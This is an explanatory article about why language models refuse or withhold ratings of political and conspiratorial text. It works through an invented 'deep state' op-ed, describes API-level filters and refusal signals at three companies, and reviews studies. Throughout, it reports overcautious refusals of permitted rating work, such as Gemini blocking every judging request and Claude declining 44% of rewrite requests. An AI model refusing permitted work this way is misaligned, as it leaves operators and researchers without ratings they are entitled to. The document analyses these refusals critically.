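# When language models refuse to rate or explain political and opinionated content

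## What it means for a model to decline a rating

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can judge text as well as write it. A reader might paste in a news article and ask whether it is credible, or a company might submit its users' posts one at a time and ask whether each breaks its rules. The model usually gives a verdict, but sometimes it gives none, or gives one without the requested explanation.

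In a *rating request*, a user asks a model to judge a supplied text with a label, a score, or a yes-or-no answer. The *rationale* is the explanation that the user requests or the model gives for the rating. A *refusal* is any response that withholds the requested rating or rationale because the model, or the platform that runs it, declines the request. Calling a response a refusal does not imply that the model has wishes or convictions.

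### The parts of a rating request

A rating request has an instruction, a standard to judge by (a written policy or a scale), the text itself, and a format for the answer. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) shows how to combine these for a downloadable model that the company trained to apply written rules to text. The operator puts the policy in the system message, which holds the standing instructions, and the text to be judged in the user message. OpenAI advises operators to divide the policy into instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what breaks the rule and what does not, and a few short borderline examples.

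In the simplest format, the model must return only 0 or 1, with no explanation or punctuation. A fuller version adds the number of the broken rule, and the fullest adds a confidence level and a rationale of one or two sentences. OpenAI says a model reasons more carefully when it has to give a rationale, though the guide includes no figures for this. The company also tells operators to provide a way to send ambiguous cases to human review. Without one, a model that must return 0 or 1 has no permitted way to signal that a text is ambiguous.

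Platforms use such requests to label posts, fill review queues and rank some material lower. Researchers use them to sort collections too large to read. For example, Glass and Miron (2026), in *COMPORCA*, had a model mark whether the answer fulfilled the request in each of 4,233,923 examples of requests and answers. A fact-checking desk might use them for a first sorting of the day's claims.

Two kinds of model rate content. A *general-purpose model*, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is trained to follow many kinds of instruction and usually also to decline some requests. A *moderation classifier* is built only to return policy labels or scores. Some classifiers, such as Llama Guard, come with a fixed list of what counts as unsafe, while gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy the operator writes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy need not concern safety, so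 an operator could ask for a label such as "opinion" or "news".

### An article about the "deep state"

Take an invented opinion article from an American newspaper, under the title "Who Runs the Country?":

> Voters elected a president who promised to shrink the federal agencies. Two years later, the agencies employ more people than before. Unelected career officials have quietly agreed to lose his orders, leak his plans and wait for his term to end. This is the deep state, and it has taken the country away from its people.

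The article names no official and cites no document. Its key phrase, "deep state," translates the Turkish *derin devlet*, a name for an alleged network of soldiers, intelligence officers and criminals working behind Turkey's elected governments. Even in Turkey's case, writers disagree about how much of this network existed. In November 1996, a deputy police chief, a member of parliament and a hit man were in the same car when it crashed. *Autocracy Generates Fear About Secret Powers*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that the resulting scandal exposed crime and corruption among officials but no larger conspiracy in control of the state. Burton, in New Lines Magazine's *When the Deep State Is All Too Real*, considers the Turkish deep state a documented fact because parliamentary inquiries in the early 2000s confirmed the existence of military units and intelligence bureaus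 that the elected government had not known about.

The phrase "deep state" entered American politics late, at least in print. Hutchings (2026), in *Deep State Conspiracism and/as Disinformation*, searched a large corpus of American English and found 286 uses since 1991. The six from before 2000 all described patients in "deep states" of mind, and the three political uses between 2000 and 2010 all concerned Turkey. More than half of the uses, 164, date from 2017–2019, after Donald Trump had taken up the phrase. Because the corpus starts in the 1990s, it cannot test the claim in Berg (2023), *Origins of the “Deep State” Trope*, that American activists used the phrase in the years after the founding of Students for a Democratic Society, a left-wing student organisation of the 1960s.

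The meaning of "deep state" now depends on who uses it. The historian Croce, in *Deeper Than the "Deep State"*, recalls that Mike Lofgren, a former congressional staffer, used it as the title of a 2016 book about lobbyists and donors who sway both parties. Lofgren described this network as "hiding mostly in plain sight" and expressly ruled out a secret cabal. In his speeches, Trump uses the term for government administrators as a whole. Horwitz denies that the United States has a deep state and sees a conflict between liberal and populist ideas of democracy. But Hutchings cites a 2020 Ipsos poll in which 40% of American respondents believed that a deep state was working to undermine Trump.

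### Four questions about one article

Someone who wants the article rated could ask at least four different questions about it, and a good answer to one may not answer another.

Whether the article is true depends on facts outside the text. Anyone with the employment figures can check whether the agencies grew. Whether officials agreed among themselves to lose orders is also a factual question, but the article gives nothing to check it against. The last sentence, about a country taken from its people, can hardly be checked. The rater has to cover all of these claims with a single label of "true" or "false", and must first decide which deep state the writer means.

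A rater can tell from the text alone that the piece is opinion, because it argues a case and draws a sweeping conclusion. The rater doesn't need a view on whether the officials did what the writer alleges.

Whether the article makes a conspiracy claim depends on how the term is defined. If the term covers any allegation that a group secretly acts together to control events, the article qualifies, because it alleges a quiet agreement. If it covers only false or unfounded allegations, as it does in much everyday use, the answer also depends on whether the allegation is true.

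*Does it break a given rule?* How hard this is to answer depends on how the rule is worded. The article clearly doesn't break a ban on threats. It doesn't break a ban on accusing named people of crimes without evidence either, since it names nobody. But a rule against "unfounded conspiracy theories about the government" would raise all the same difficulties as the questions about truth and conspiracy.

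Human raters also conflate these questions. In 2021 the East StratCom Task Force, a European Union unit that catalogues Kremlin-linked disinformation, listed an article from a Russian government-hosted website as an instance of the deep-state narrative. Hutchings objects that it was an opinion piece, that it used the phrase only once, in its last sentence, and that its author introduced the conspiracy story as just one version of events, though he grants that the author reported the story approvingly. The entry makes better sense as an answer to "does this article pass on a Kremlin narrative?" than to "does this article state a falsehood?", but readers can easily take it as an answer to the second question because the database is headed "disinformation".

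### Forms of non-answer

Suppose a user gives a model the invented article and asks it to rate, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely), how far the article rests on a claim that a group secretly acts together to control events, and to give the reason in one sentence. Under that definition, a 4 or a 5 is the defensible score. None of the replies below, also invented, fully does what the user asked.

| Form | Invented reply | Is it a refusal? |
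|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | "I can't rate political articles." | Yes |
| Platform block | "Error: content filter triggered." | Yes, by a filter around the model |
| Abstention | "I don't have enough evidence about these agencies to give a score." | No |
| Deflection | "People have long argued about the civil service. Shall I summarise the debate?" | No |
| Neutral default | "3. The article offers one perspective among several." | No |
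| Malformed output | "Fairly high, I'd say, though not in every paragraph." | No; a program waiting for a digit cannot use it |
| Rating without rationale | "4" | Only if the model declines to explain |

A reply can claim to decline a rating and still give one, as in "I shouldn't judge politics, but this is a 4". The same problem arises with requests for harmful material. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 16 models' replies to such requests by what they delivered, ignoring what they announced. Its middle category, partial compliance, covers replies that deliver a recognisable part of the task. A bare "4" would belong there. In 90% of the non-compliant replies the wording rejected the request outright, and in the other 10% the reader had to infer the refusal. These percentages cover refusals to produce harmful output, so they do not show how often models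 would be as direct when declining a rating.

An *abstention* gives no rating and cites a lack of knowledge or evidence. Abstentions cause the most trouble because researchers classify them differently. Li and colleagues would classify them as non-compliance due to lack of capacity, a reason they found in only 1% of their refusals, compared with 70% that cited ethics. Glass and Miron count any reply that withholds the requested content as non-compliant, whatever the reason, unless the reply is "not enough information" and the request listed that as an option. Under that rule, adding "cannot tell" to the scale would turn an abstention into a valid rating even if the model's view of the article stayed the same. The classification matters in practice. When Glass and Miron gave a second model the same instructions, it agreed with only 19.5% of the cases that their main model had marked non-compliant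 on all five passes, mostly because it accepted "the text does not support an answer" as an answer.

The question also affects how believable an abstention is. If a model is asked whether officials really lost the president's orders and gives missing evidence as its reason for abstaining, it is probably right. The same reason would be odd if the question were whether the article is opinion, since all the evidence is on the page.

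A *deflection* changes the subject or sends the user elsewhere without giving the rating or explicitly refusing to. Only the lack of an explicit refusal sets it apart, because refusals often redirect the user too. Li and colleagues found an offer of some other help in 55% of the refusals they studied. A *neutral default* is harder to spot because it looks like a rating. A 3 may be an honest judgement of an evenly mixed text. It is a neutral default only if the text supports a definite score, which can only be established by reading the text.

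A model's *refusal rate* is the share of requests it refuses, and its *coverage* is the share of items for which it returns a usable rating. If a library submits 1,000 articles and receives 925 usable ratings, 20 refusals, 30 abstentions, 10 deflections and 15 malformed replies, the refusal rate is 2% and coverage is 92.5%. Both figures would be the same even if 100 of the 925 ratings were neutral defaults.

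### Rating a text and writing one

The requests "Write an opinion article saying that the deep state is blocking the president" and "Rate this opinion article about the deep state" share a subject and most of their vocabulary, but only the first requires the model to produce new political persuasion. To comply with the second, the model gives a digit and perhaps a sentence about an article that already exists.

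The sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide gives every item two labels, one for whether the text contains spam and one for whether it asks for spam to be produced. "Shop this site", followed by a web address, counts as spam but not as a request for it. "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" counts only as a request.

Developers' rules can also separate the two. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version limited what a model may generate but let it transform restricted or sensitive text that the user had supplied. Only sexual content involving minors was forbidden in both cases. Transforming a text may not include rating it, but a score reproduces far less of the text than a translation does, so a developer who permits translation has little reason to forbid scoring. If a model declines a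 request that the rules allow, that is a *false refusal*. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

Much of the research on political refusals measures writing, and its figures may not show how often models decline to rate content. Li and colleagues' study includes both kinds of task, with very different results. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of the 16 models. Of the 3,200 replies, 77% did not comply, and a safety filter blocked a further 2%. They then had another model, GPT-5.5, classify the replies, which is a rating task, and it refused to classify 0.5% of them, or about 16.

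This comparison is not controlled, because a single model did the rating and sixteen did the writing, and most of the replies that GPT-5.5 had to classify were themselves refusals, which did not contain the harmful material requested. It also doesn't show that rating always draws fewer refusals than writing. A request to write a hateful post may only describe it, while a request to rate one has to include the post, with any slurs, so a filter that scans the incoming text will detect more objectionable material in the rating request.

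## Where in the system a refusal arises

Suppose a newspaper's program sends the invented "deep state" article to a general-purpose model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and asks for a score from 1 to 5 with a one-sentence reason. The rating can be lost at four points. A filter may block the request before the model answers, the model may refuse instead of giving a score, a filter may block the answer on its way back, or the newspaper's program may misread the reply.

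According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, and Google's *Safety settings* and *Safety and content filters*, the program would receive something different from each company. The OpenAI input error comes from a user's post on the company's forum, *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*

| What stops the rating | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
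| Filter on the request | An error with the code `invalid_prompt` | A normal response with the stop reason `refusal` and no text | An error with a code such as `safety`; on Google Cloud, a `blockReason` and no answer |
| The model | Prose, or a message in a `refusal` field if the program required a fixed format | Prose | Prose |
| Filter on the answer | The finish reason `content_filter`, possibly with part of an answer | The stop reason `refusal`, possibly after part of an answer | An error with the code `safety`; on Google Cloud, the finish reason `SAFETY` and an empty answer |

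### Filters on the request

Google's adjustable filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and prompts designed to bypass the safeguards. They are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later, but protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, are always on. No filter covers politics, so the deep-state article should pass. But if a company uses Gemini to rate hateful posts and turns on the hate-speech filter, the filter will block many of the posts the company most wants rated. At the strictest setting, it blocks anything with even a low probability of being hate speech.

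Anthropic runs safety classifiers on its recent Claude models. Four of their categories cover cyberattacks, biological harm, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. A fifth, `general_harms`, covers the rest of the company's usage policy, and there is no separate category for politics here either.

Anthropic warns that a prompt can trigger the category for extracting reasoning by asking for an output field named "reasoning" or "thinking", which are natural names for the field where a rater explains a score. The newspaper could fail to get a rating because of a field name, whatever the article was about. Anthropic advises asking for a short explanation or for the evidence behind the result, and changing the prompt instead of trying another model.

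OpenAI's input error includes a message that the prompt was "flagged as potentially violating our usage policy". In another forum thread, *GPT-5.1 "Invalid Prompt" errors for innocent Icelandic texts*, a developer reported getting this error on harmless material "maybe 5%-10%" of the time. That is one person's rough estimate, but if it is close, some articles from an Icelandic newspaper would go unrated for reasons unrelated to politics.

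Requests can also fail because of what the same customer sent earlier. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels gets errors and a warning email, and loses access if it continues, usually after seven days. OpenAI can also block a single end user, whose later requests all fail. If a platform identified each poster to OpenAI as the end user, one block would stop it from getting ratings for anything that person posted afterwards, however mild. For now the company names only suspicious biological and chemical activity as grounds for such blocks.

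### The model's own answer

A request that passes the filters reaches the model, whose training has made some answers more likely than others. Developers produce refusals by training the model on harmful requests and reinforcing replies that decline them. They want the model to learn which requests are harmful, but harmful requests tend to share vocabulary as well as purpose, so the model may learn to refuse based on the vocabulary.

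A request to write a racist post may contain a slur, and so may a request to label one. If the training examples include many refusals of the first kind of request but few labels in response to the second, the model may learn to refuse any request that contains the slur. The same could happen with political subjects if developers train a model to avoid partisan persuasion but rarely give it examples of analysing partisan text. Outsiders seldom see the training examples, so they can rarely confirm that this is why a particular model declined. A refusal also does not prove that the model is unable to judge the content, since some models correctly label requests that they refuse to fulfil.

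OpenAI now uses a method it calls safe completion, which trains the model on whether its answer is safe. The older method, refusal training, taught the model to decide from the request whether to answer at all. The change should help with ratings, because a number is a very safe answer even when the text being rated is nasty. OpenAI reports that safe completion made GPT-5 safer and more helpful than refusal training did, based on controlled experiments and a comparison with its earlier model o3. That result covers requests in general, so the effect on rating requests may be larger or smaller.

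A refusal written by the model is hard for a program to recognise. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes it as a standard text response, whereas refusals from the classifiers are marked. OpenAI's API has a `refusal` field, but a user who posted two sample responses in *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true* found the field empty even though the text read "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." The finish reason was `stop`, the same as for a completed answer.

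The `refusal` field works as intended when the program uses Structured Outputs, a setting that makes the model's answer follow a prescribed layout. A refusal may not fit the layout, so OpenAI puts it in this field. However, OpenAI warns that the model will always try to fill in the layout and may invent values when the input has nothing to do with it. If the newspaper's program permits only the digits 1 to 5, the model may still give a 3 to an article that the scale doesn't suit. OpenAI suggests telling the model what to return in such cases, and the layout can also allow an empty value.

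### Filters on the answer

A request for a score and a reason could fail where a request for the score alone would have succeeded, because the model may quote the rated text in its reason and an output filter may flag it. A bare "4" contains almost nothing to flag. On Google Cloud, the hate-speech filter checks the model's response if the operator has switched it on, and Google has further codes for sensitive personal information and for possible recitation of existing material.

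The companies also differ in how much of a blocked answer they return. Google Cloud removes the answer, so the program receives no text. OpenAI may return the first part of the answer. If that part contains the score but breaks off in the middle of the reason, a program that doesn't check whether the answer is complete will record a finished rating. Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output that precedes a refusal.

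### The program that reads the reply

Many of these refusals reach the receiving software marked as successes, so an operator who watches only the error rate will miss them. Anthropic returns a classifier refusal with HTTP status 200, the web's code for a successful request. In batches, where a company submits thousands of requests at once, it also marks refused requests "succeeded".

A simple program can turn a refusal into a rating. If it records the first digit in each reply and the model writes, "I can't rate this article from 1 to 5," the newspaper's table will show a 1, the score for an article that makes no conspiracy claim. Evaluation software can also hide refusals. By default, the evaluation tool of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats a refusal as "just another model output", which is then typically scored. Depending on how the scorer handles non-answers,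 the refusal may be recorded as a wrong answer.

Some programs avoid refusals by passing the request to another model. Anthropic can do this within a single call if the developer turns the option on, and the response includes the name of the model that answered. In a set of ratings, the second model then scores the articles that set off the first model's classifiers, and the two models may use the scale differently. If the program rates many articles in one long conversation, the second model may also score articles that would not have set off the classifiers, because Anthropic may send later turns straight to it for about an hour.

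The opposite mistake is to count every empty reply as a refusal. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes empty replies with the stop reason `end_turn`, which occur because Claude treats its turn as finished, typically after using a tool such as web search. An answer cut off by the length limit before the score appears is not a refusal either.

### Error, canned and generated refusals

Researchers studying many models need categories that work for every company's API. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) sorts refusals into three kinds by what the API returns. The researchers asked 14 models to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages, and counted 3.3% of the 156,486 responses as refusals. The categories also apply to requests to rate text, but the refusal rate for those could be quite different.

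An *error refusal* is a moderation error returned in place of a response, which the researchers found in the program's logs. A *canned refusal* is a preset message that replaces the model's answer. The researchers assumed a refusal was canned if exactly the same text appeared in response to enough different prompts. All other refusals are *generated refusals*, which the model writes itself. To find these, the researchers gave a second model each response with the person's Wikipedia page and asked whether the response broadly matched the page, did not match it, or was a refusal.

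Noels and colleagues assume that errors and canned messages come from filters around the model, and that refusals the model generates itself come from its training. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT gave canned messages, as did the Chinese model Wenxiaoyan in rare cases. Every model generated some refusals. Gemini returned far more errors with its default filters than with its adjustable filters turned off. The filters probably explain this difference, although the two sets of answers also came from different versions of Gemini.

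The method needs changes before anyone uses it on ratings. When every prompt asks for the same thing, a model may write "I can't rate political articles" hundreds of times in identical words, and a count of repetitions would classify the model's own refusals as canned. Anthropic's classifier refusals don't fit well either, since they arrive without an error and often without text. The category of generated refusals is also broad, including a YandexGPT reply about Hunter Biden that only pointed to a search page, which is a deflection, and some replies in which a model said it did not know the person, which are abstentions.

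### The judge that blocked every request

A model failed at a whole rating task in *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether chatbots hold back more on their websites than through their APIs. In October 2025, the researchers gave 100 statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 by both routes. The statements covered religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other sensitive subjects, and ranged from "What happened in Tiananmen Square?" to open declarations of hatred. Judges then decided whether the website and API answers were similar, and whether one, both or neither was "moderated", meaning that it filtered or withheld something.

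The researchers had planned to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of the judges for this rating task, but it blocked all their attempts to have it judge moderation, "citing safety reasons". They used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, and both completed the task. The paper gives no refusal count for either, but for both judges and both chatbots, the four possible labels add up to 100% of the 100 pairs, so every pair seems to have received a verdict. GPT-4o may have needed several tries for some pairs, because the researchers' program repeated a request up to five times if the reply didn't match a permitted label.

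It is unclear which part of Google's system blocked the requests. The paper reports neither the error code nor the number of attempts, which may have been small. The offensive statements alone can't explain the block, because the same model had responded to them through the same API, with replies averaging 2,333 characters. A judging prompt adds two answers and instructions about moderation, and something in that combination presumably caused the block. The adjustable filters are an unlikely cause if they were already off by default in October 2025 and the researchers left them off. A differently worded prompt might have got a full set of labels from Gemini.

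The study's main finding, that websites are stricter than APIs, depends on judges who disagreed widely. Claude rated the website's answer as more moderated than the API's in 42 of 100 cases for Gemini and 78 for ChatGPT, and the API's as more moderated in 6 and 5. The two human annotators found hardly any difference (6 against 4 for Gemini, and 3 against 1 for ChatGPT). A separate classifier marked more of Gemini's API answers as moderated (89%) than its website answers (78%), the opposite of the main finding. Claude agreed with the humans on only 14% of ChatGPT's answers, so a judge that labels every answer may still label them poorly.

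The way users access a model may still matter. An earlier study by the same group, *There Is No War in Ba Sing Se*, found that DeepSeek's rate of "soft" moderation was 15.2% higher, in relative terms, when the researchers ran the model themselves than when they used its API. Both studies measured how models answer sensitive questions. A model used for ratings is best tested through the same type of access that the newspaper or platform will use.

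### What the developers' rules allow

For OpenAI's models, whether a refusal is false depends on the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that one section of the February 2025 version was meant to cover every reason a model should refuse. In Mowshowitz's list of its rules, the one that comes closest to covering the deep-state article is a ban on helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. Scoring an article for a newspaper doesn't manipulate anyone, so a refusal would be hard to justify under that version.

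The reorganised version of October 2026 puts more weight on judgement. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises its values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what people are trying to do and helping them do it. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and respect for human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. A new subsection covers how the model should use context to work out what someone wants. All of this favours giving the newspaper its score and noting any doubt. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases, and rating a contested political article could easily be one.

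Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to handle divisive political questions much as a civil servant or mediator would, presenting the main views fairly and, by default, not volunteering a personal opinion. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and Anthropic wants Claude to say so plainly when the evidence is clear.

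A rule like this leaves room for ratings, but a model can apply it too widely. Consider three questions about the invented article:

- Do you agree with it?
- Is there a deep state in the United States?
- How far does the article rest on a claim that a group secretly acts together to control events?

The first asks for a personal opinion, and a model that follows the constitution may politely decline. The second is partly a matter of evidence and partly of definition, so the model can explain both. The third is about the article's text, so someone who believes in the deep state and someone who thinks it a fantasy should give the article the same high score. But all three concern the same divisive subject and ask for a judgement, so a model trained to hold back on the first may also hold back on the third. "I don't take sides on political issues" is a reasonable reply to the first, but as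 a reply to the third it suggests that the model has treated a rating of the text as a political opinion.

Some requests mix the two. If the newspaper asks whether the article is "fair" without defining the word, the model has to supply its own standard, which may reflect its political assumptions. Refusing such a request is easier to defend than refusing to apply a definition the newspaper has written out.

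Models don't always follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against these rules, mainly by having each company's own model judge whether the company's models had followed them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's models tended to do better on avoiding judgemental refusals and presenting varied political opinions, and worse on avoiding political manipulation. These scores predate both companies' current documents. OpenAI has said that its models do not yet fully follow the October 2026 version of its rules, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). A model may therefore still refuse to give a rating that the published rules allow.

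## Political reports and "deep state" claims

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether models refuse to rate "deep state" reports. Such a test would give a model two versions of the same article, one using "deep state" and the other "civil service", and compare how often it refused each. There also seems to be no published example of such a refusal, though most refusals in private chats are never made public. The available evidence covers related material, such as political headlines, conspiracy posts and requests for help with political activity. In most of it, the models gave a rating.

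The closest case to a refusal comes from a blog. In *LLMs and Protected Narratives*, Hargadon (2026) describes asking Claude to apply an investigative framework to the mRNA COVID vaccines. The framework lists alternative explanations an investigator would raise and gives some sense of whether anyone might be deceiving the public, without asking for a verdict. Hargadon reports that Claude refused, although several other models had applied the framework to the same subject. This is one user's account of a request about vaccines, and Claude was asked to produce a list of suspicions, which is closer to writing than to rating a supplied text.

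### A headline that ChatGPT called baseless

The clearest example of a model rating a "deep state" claim comes from January 2023, when DeVerna, Yan and colleagues gave ChatGPT 40 published headlines about American politics, half of them true and half false. Their 2024 paper, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, reports the study. They told ChatGPT they had seen each claim that day and asked, "Do you think that this is likely to be true?" One of the false headlines was "Special Forces Arrest Deep State Dr. Anthony Fauci", about the immunologist who advised the White House during the pandemic. It came from Real Raw News, a website that publishes false stories with a disclaimer about humour and satire.

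ChatGPT rated the claim highly unlikely and explained why. It described Fauci as a respected figure, called the idea of such an arrest "baseless and not supported by any credible sources", and advised checking the story before sharing it. The phrase "deep state" doesn't seem to have mattered much, since ChatGPT answered very similarly when a headline without the phrase claimed that Delta Force soldiers had arrested Chelsea Clinton.

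The rating was correct, but the rationale was weaker than it looked. Real Raw News published the story in April 2022, and in its reply to another headline ChatGPT gave 2021 as its knowledge cutoff. It had no information on whether soldiers had arrested Fauci in 2022, so it judged how plausible the story was and treated the absence of news reports as evidence against it. The same reasoning failed on a true September 2022 headline about a company that urged its shareholders to delay a merger with Donald Trump's media firm. ChatGPT had no credible reports of this either, and wrongly judged the claim false. The human fact-checkers had better evidence on Fauci, who had appeared live on television the day after the supposed arrest.

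ChatGPT judged 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it judged three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. The researchers sorted every reply as "true", "false" or "unsure", with no separate category for refusals. But the unsure replies often described the event as possible and added that the model had no information about it, which makes them abstentions. If all 15 unsure replies count as abstentions, ChatGPT gave a verdict on 25 of the 40 headlines, for a coverage of 62.5%. Most of the abstentions seem to come from the model's lack of recent knowledge, because the true headlines were generally newer than the false ones. Prompts that allowed only "true" or "false" did not improve ChatGPT's overall accuracy.

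DeVerna and colleagues also showed the headlines to 2,159 Americans, some of whom saw ChatGPT's replies. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by about 9 percentage points, though this result is based on only two headlines. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief fell by about 13 points.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI no longer offers that version of GPT-3.5, and a current model with web search could look for evidence that Fauci was still free.

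### Labelling conspiracy posts

Researchers also use models to decide whether posts make conspiracy claims, a task that usually doesn't require checking whether the claims are true. For *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media*, Cheng, Quelle and Hale (2026) searched Twitter posts about COVID-19 for keywords linked to conspiracy theories, then had GPT-4o mini remove the irrelevant posts. The prompt asked for a rationale of up to 15 words and a label of 1 or 0 for each post. The model removed 22% of the posts, leaving 446,829.

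The prompt described conspiracy theories as often involving secret plots, cover-ups or the manipulation of information by influential groups. The invented article "Who Runs the Country?" would probably get a 1 under that description, whether or not officials really lost the president's orders. The question in the prompt was whether a post was *relevant* to a conspiracy theory, so a post mocking the deep-state theory might also get a 1.

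To choose a model, Cheng and colleagues compared 12 models with human annotators on 150 posts. GPT-4o mini had the best F1, a common score for this kind of labelling, which combines two measures:

- *Precision* is the share of the posts the model labelled as conspiracy-related that the humans had also labelled that way. GPT-4o mini's was 0.96.
- *Recall* is the share of the posts the humans labelled as conspiracy-related that the model found. GPT-4o mini's was 0.85.

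F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4o mini's precision of 0.96 and recall of 0.85 give an F1 of 2 × 0.96 × 0.85 ÷ 1.81, or 0.90. Given 100 conspiracy posts among others, a model with these scores would find 85 and wrongly flag three or four of the others. F1 is well below the ordinary average when precision and recall are far apart. A model that correctly flagged one of the 100 conspiracy posts and nothing else would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.01, and its F1 would be about 0.02.

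The comparison doesn't report refusal rates, and readers can't work them out from F1 scores alone. GPT-4o mini labelled 93% of the 150 posts correctly, so it missed 10 or 11. If the researchers counted refusals as errors, the model refused at most 11 posts. If they excluded refusals from the calculation, the scores don't limit how many posts it could have refused.

Another part of the study offers better evidence about the phrase itself. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini list who did what to whom in each post, using instructions that included ten worked examples. One example was a post describing the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as "full of deep staters", so the model received a version of the phrase with every batch of posts. It still returned enough results for the researchers to analyse. Extracting claims is not the same as rating them, but this part of the study would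 have failed if the phrase alone reliably caused refusals.

Models can also rate text about political subjects. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) used GPT-4o to assess what participants wrote after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The model had to answer only YES or NO to whether each person showed some suspicion of a conspiracy. It did not have to decide whether a conspiracy existed.

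Scores fall when there are more than two labels. In *RAAR*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models on COVID-19 tweets that could be "Conspiracy", "Related" or "Unrelated". They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones. GPT-4.1 labelled 78% of the tweets correctly, but its macro-F1 was 0.54, which means it did badly on at least one label. Its macro-F1 rose to 0.76 when the researchers added similar tweets with their correct labels to the prompt. A model that struggles to apply a definition may therefore benefit more from examples than from being told it may answer.

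The same researchers found that their own model, RAAR-14B, leaned towards the label "Conspiracy" when a tweet used openly conspiratorial terms, and sometimes missed conspiracy claims written in neutral or technical language. Such a model could misclassify a news report that only quotes a term like "deep state".

Rationales can be wrong even when the model gives them readily. *Classifying Conspiratorial Narratives At Scale* (2024) includes the post "Turkey rocked by 7M Quake hours after France attack". A GPT model said it was not a conspiracy theory because it described no hidden agenda. The human annotator disagreed because the post presented two unrelated events as if the first had caused the second. The model also missed a post that, according to the annotator, drew on the "Cultural Marxism" conspiracy theory without naming it.

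### When "none" is the wrong answer

An operator can ask which kinds of conspiratorial reasoning a text contains instead of whether it is a conspiracy theory. In *CONSPIRED*, Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,974 excerpts from conspiracy articles for six traits. These include "nefarious intent", the assumption that the supposed conspirators mean harm, and "immune to evidence", treating counter-evidence as part of the plot. A rater can identify these traits without deciding whether the theory is true. The invented article would probably show nefarious intent and perhaps "overriding suspicion", an extreme distrust of official accounts.

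Models did this moderately well. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best macro-F1 for naming the main trait was 61, from the open model Llama 3.1 70B, and GPT-4o reached 59. The human annotators scored 70 against the final labels, so people found the task difficult too. For naming every trait in an excerpt, the best model scored 43 and the annotators scored 62.

Bates and colleagues noticed that models often chose no trait or fell back on the two most common ones. The first prompt allowed the answer that no trait applied. When they required Llama to choose a trait every time, its score improved, and they concluded that uncertainty had held the model back more than the difficulty of the task. But every excerpt in this collection had at least one trait, so requiring an answer was unlikely to lower the score. In a newspaper's archive, where most articles contain no conspiracy theory, the same instruction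 would force the model to assign a conspiratorial trait to every article, including routine reports on subjects such as school budgets.

The paper calls these "none" answers abstentions. They differ from the abstentions in the headline study because "none" was an answer the prompt allowed, and the model's output didn't cite a lack of evidence. An operator who sees "none" beside a deep-state article can't tell from the label whether the model detected no trait or avoided choosing one.

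*CONSPIRED* also compares rating with writing. The researchers asked six models to make 50 of the excerpts "sound more journalistic". Claude Sonnet 4 refused 44% of these requests outright and GPT-4o refused 6% (the paper calls these replies "deflected"). When both models had to identify traits under the same conditions, Claude scored 57 for the main trait and GPT-4o scored 59. Claude would probably have scored much lower if it had also refused 44% of the rating requests and the researchers had counted those refusals as errors.

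Claude's refusals to polish conspiracy articles therefore don't seem to have extended to analysing them. The comparison is indirect, because the researchers did not report refusals of the rating task separately and the 50 excerpts for rewriting were specially selected.

### Four models label requests about political action

The best evidence of a model declining to rate political text comes from a study of Chinese models, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026). Liu, Yu and colleagues first asked models to help an ordinary citizen with lawful, peaceful political activities. They then asked four of the models only to label the same requests.

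The researchers built 216 political requests from 18 subjects, such as pension reform and rules for online speech. Each subject came in 12 versions, which differed in three ways:

- The citizen wanted either to organise other people, for instance in a petition or a strike, or to research and write something alone.
- The citizen either supported or opposed the government's policy.
- The places were in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented location.

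Within each set, only the city names and the word for the government changed from country to country. For example, a request about election procedures could mention Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or the invented cities of Kingsport and Fairhaven. The researchers added 12 non-political requests, including one about a charity book drive in Guangzhou and Wuhan.

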